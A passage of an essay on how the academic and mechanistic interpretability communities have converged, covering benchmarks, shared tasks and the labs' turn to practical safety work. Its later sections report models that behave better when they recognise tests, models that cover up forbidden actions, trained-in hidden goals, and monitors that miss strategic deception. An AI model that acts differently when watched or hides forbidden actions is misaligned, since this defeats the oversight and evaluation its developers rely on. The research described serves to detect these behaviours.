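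The track tests only whether a method can find a variable that someone has already named. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to discover unnamed variables, which the benchmark does not measure. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a compatible conclusion from its own work, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but it recommends building a dataset to study something already identified.

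The IOI entry combines the two communities' work most closely. Wang and colleagues had found by exploration that the S-inhibition heads carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues turned this finding into a high-level model with two variables, position and identity, then tested whether they could be separated. A search over whole heads matched position to three of the four heads and identity to the fourth. DAS, which could use parts of heads, reduced the error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity.

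### Later entries and an old warning

A 2025 competition added new methods, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues compared with the original ones in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Only four teams took part, three of them in the circuit track.

One of the circuit teams repeatedly resampled the training data and dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. This addresses some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. The method matched or slightly improved on the best original scores for IOI in most models, but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for an older method (lower is better). Another team averaged several methods' scores and did best at finding circuits that perform well, but no method was best on both measures.

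The only team in the causal variable track added non-linear steps to DAS. This raised average IIA from 58% to 70% for the variable representing a city's country in Llama. The organisers called the gains significant but asked for more controls, citing Sutter and colleagues' work on non-linear maps and the older problem of probes that memorise. The team used its most flexible component only during training, which may reduce these problems, but a higher score can't rule them out.

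The arithmetic task has the same problem. Mueller and colleagues originally wrote that beating their weak scores for the carried one would take "genuine progress". Sutter and colleagues have since found an alignment that controls the carry in the same Llama model, but the model adds almost as well when the aligned feature is removed. The benchmark would benefit from a second score that measures how removing a proposed feature affects the model's performance.

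### Shared people, money and workshops

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a joint research agenda. Its authors include Lindsey from Anthropic, Nanda from Google DeepMind, and Geiger and Bau from the academic side. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, also lists Geiger, Mueller, Bau and Belinkov with Sharkey under a single agenda.

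Some researchers from the two sides also have ties to the same company. By 2026 Geiger was affiliated with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, also works there, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Funding has also crossed between the two communities. Geiger, Belinkov and Bau worked on the benchmark with grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Belinkov was among those who complained in 2023 that circuits researchers ignored earlier NLP work.

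Both communities contributed to the benchmark's best circuit method. Nanda described attribution patching in 2023. In 2024, Syed, Rager and Conmy published a version for edges at BlackboxNLP, the academic workshop, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov presented a refinement at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. In 2025, BlackboxNLP used Olah's term, "mechanistic interpretability", for its own competition. Barez and colleagues also say that previously scattered communities are increasingly converging under that name.

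These examples come from prominent researchers, who are the most likely to know people on the other side. They show that collaboration has become normal among such researchers, but they are weaker evidence of what a typical newcomer reads or cites.

### The differences that remain

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* separates *reverse engineering*, which first locates components and then works out what they do, from *concept-based* work, which starts with a concept and then looks for where the model represents it. The benchmark's two tracks follow a similar division. Individual researchers combine the two approaches, but the joint agenda does not recommend one over the other.

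The two sides have moved closer in practice on qualitative evidence. A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025 examined why Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate on two-choice questions when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. Accuracy on 129 questions fell from 100% to 48.1%. Their evidence suggested that features for harm and refusal together kept certain attention heads from attending to the right answer. It favoured this over the other explanations they considered, including that the model had come to believe the wrong answer. Suppressing one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

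This is much closer to a controlled experiment than to Hooke's drawings. But suppressing a feature can affect the answer by several routes, so the recovery alone does not prove that attention was the important one. Guessing would also score about 50% on two-choice questions, so an accuracy of 48.1% can't by itself show whether the model was choosing wrong answers or could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

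The study also shows how the two sides' publishing habits differ. Anthropic published it among its informal notes, while the academic competition appeared in workshop proceedings. Anthropic's October 2026 notes describe an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, with the full experiments on the forum LessWrong. Barez and colleagues colour-code some citations in their survey by whether the work was formally published. Informal notes reach other researchers sooner, and Anthropic released code with the October tool so readers can check some of it, but nobody outside the team has to approve the controls before publication.

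Researchers seem to credit earlier work better than they used to, though the evidence is thin. Barez and colleagues, who include Naomi Saphra, trace the field back to neural network research in the 1980s and give substantial space to the probing work of 2016–2019. Google DeepMind's team says its approach is not unique and acknowledges help from academic researchers.

Complaints about the circuits community's culture continue. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability blamed "genius worship" of Olah for letting one approach dominate for years, and called its disappointing results foreseeable. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* responds to the charge of disappointing results by defending full understanding as a goal and arguing that researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a feature's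 real activations with those predicted from its written explanation, and check whether the model still performs well. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Both measures would be familiar to academic researchers. They answer the charge that progress can't be measured, but not the complaint about whose ideas get attention.

### The turn to practical usefulness

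Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. It had been disappointed by progress in the field, including its own. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features, but it couldn't tell what an improvement on this measure meant. It learned more by testing the practical prediction that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly didn't.

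The team now looks for evidence from proxy tasks, its measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. A proxy task can still test understanding. In one example from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. A proxy task can also be a falsifiable prediction, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. If the prediction succeeds, the team does not require a full account of the mechanism. It also warns that a proxy can mislead, since a lie detector that catches only thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

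Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team previously aimed mainly to fully understand networks by breaking them into parts. It now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss problems. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including cases where they tried to cover up forbidden actions.

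Lindsey's update discusses priorities and sets no general standard of evidence, but a tool the team published that May shows how the team checks this kind of work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions.

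The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other interpretability methods and with changes to the prompts. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than those using baseline methods. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful for finding problems, but weaker evidence that any single description is correct. Lindsey says tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

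### Does usefulness settle the disagreement?

Researchers from both communities can compete on some practical tests, such as finding a hidden goal, because the goal is the same whether they start with a hypothesis or with a plot. Academic researchers also already use some of DeepMind's tests. The DeepMind team counts predicting the result of an intervention as a proxy task, and an interchange intervention tests such a prediction.

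A method can be useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as with the unlearning method RMU. That may not matter to someone who only wants the method to work, but it matters to someone who wants to understand the model. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises using interpretability tools while judging success by a chosen downstream measure. A commenter on DeepMind's post also objected that demanding predictable benefits steers people away from curiosity-driven science, which often leads to the biggest discoveries. Someone in the same discussion replied that most progress is incremental. Both claims could be true, but neither helps to decide whether a particular explanation is correct.

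DeepMind's main example, Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows why the older question is hard to avoid. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

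If the vector only removed the model's awareness of the test, then 8% is a better estimate of how it behaves outside tests. If the vector also damaged the model or pushed it towards bad behaviour, the intervention may have caused some of the 8%. The DeepMind team names telling these cases apart as a core difficulty of such work. The illusion dispute is about a similar question, whether an intervention reveals what a model normally does or makes it do something new. Useful controls would be random vectors of the same size and a check on whether the model's other behaviour stays the same.

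How much this matters depends on the use. Developers can test a monitor on cases where they already know whether the model misbehaved, and a monitor that catches most of the misbehaviour is valuable even if nobody knows why it works. Investigators trying to find out why a model hid a forbidden action usually have no known answer to check against. They have to show that the proposed cause affected the behaviour and that a rival explanation would not fit equally well. Both communities meant their advice on rigor to help with this.
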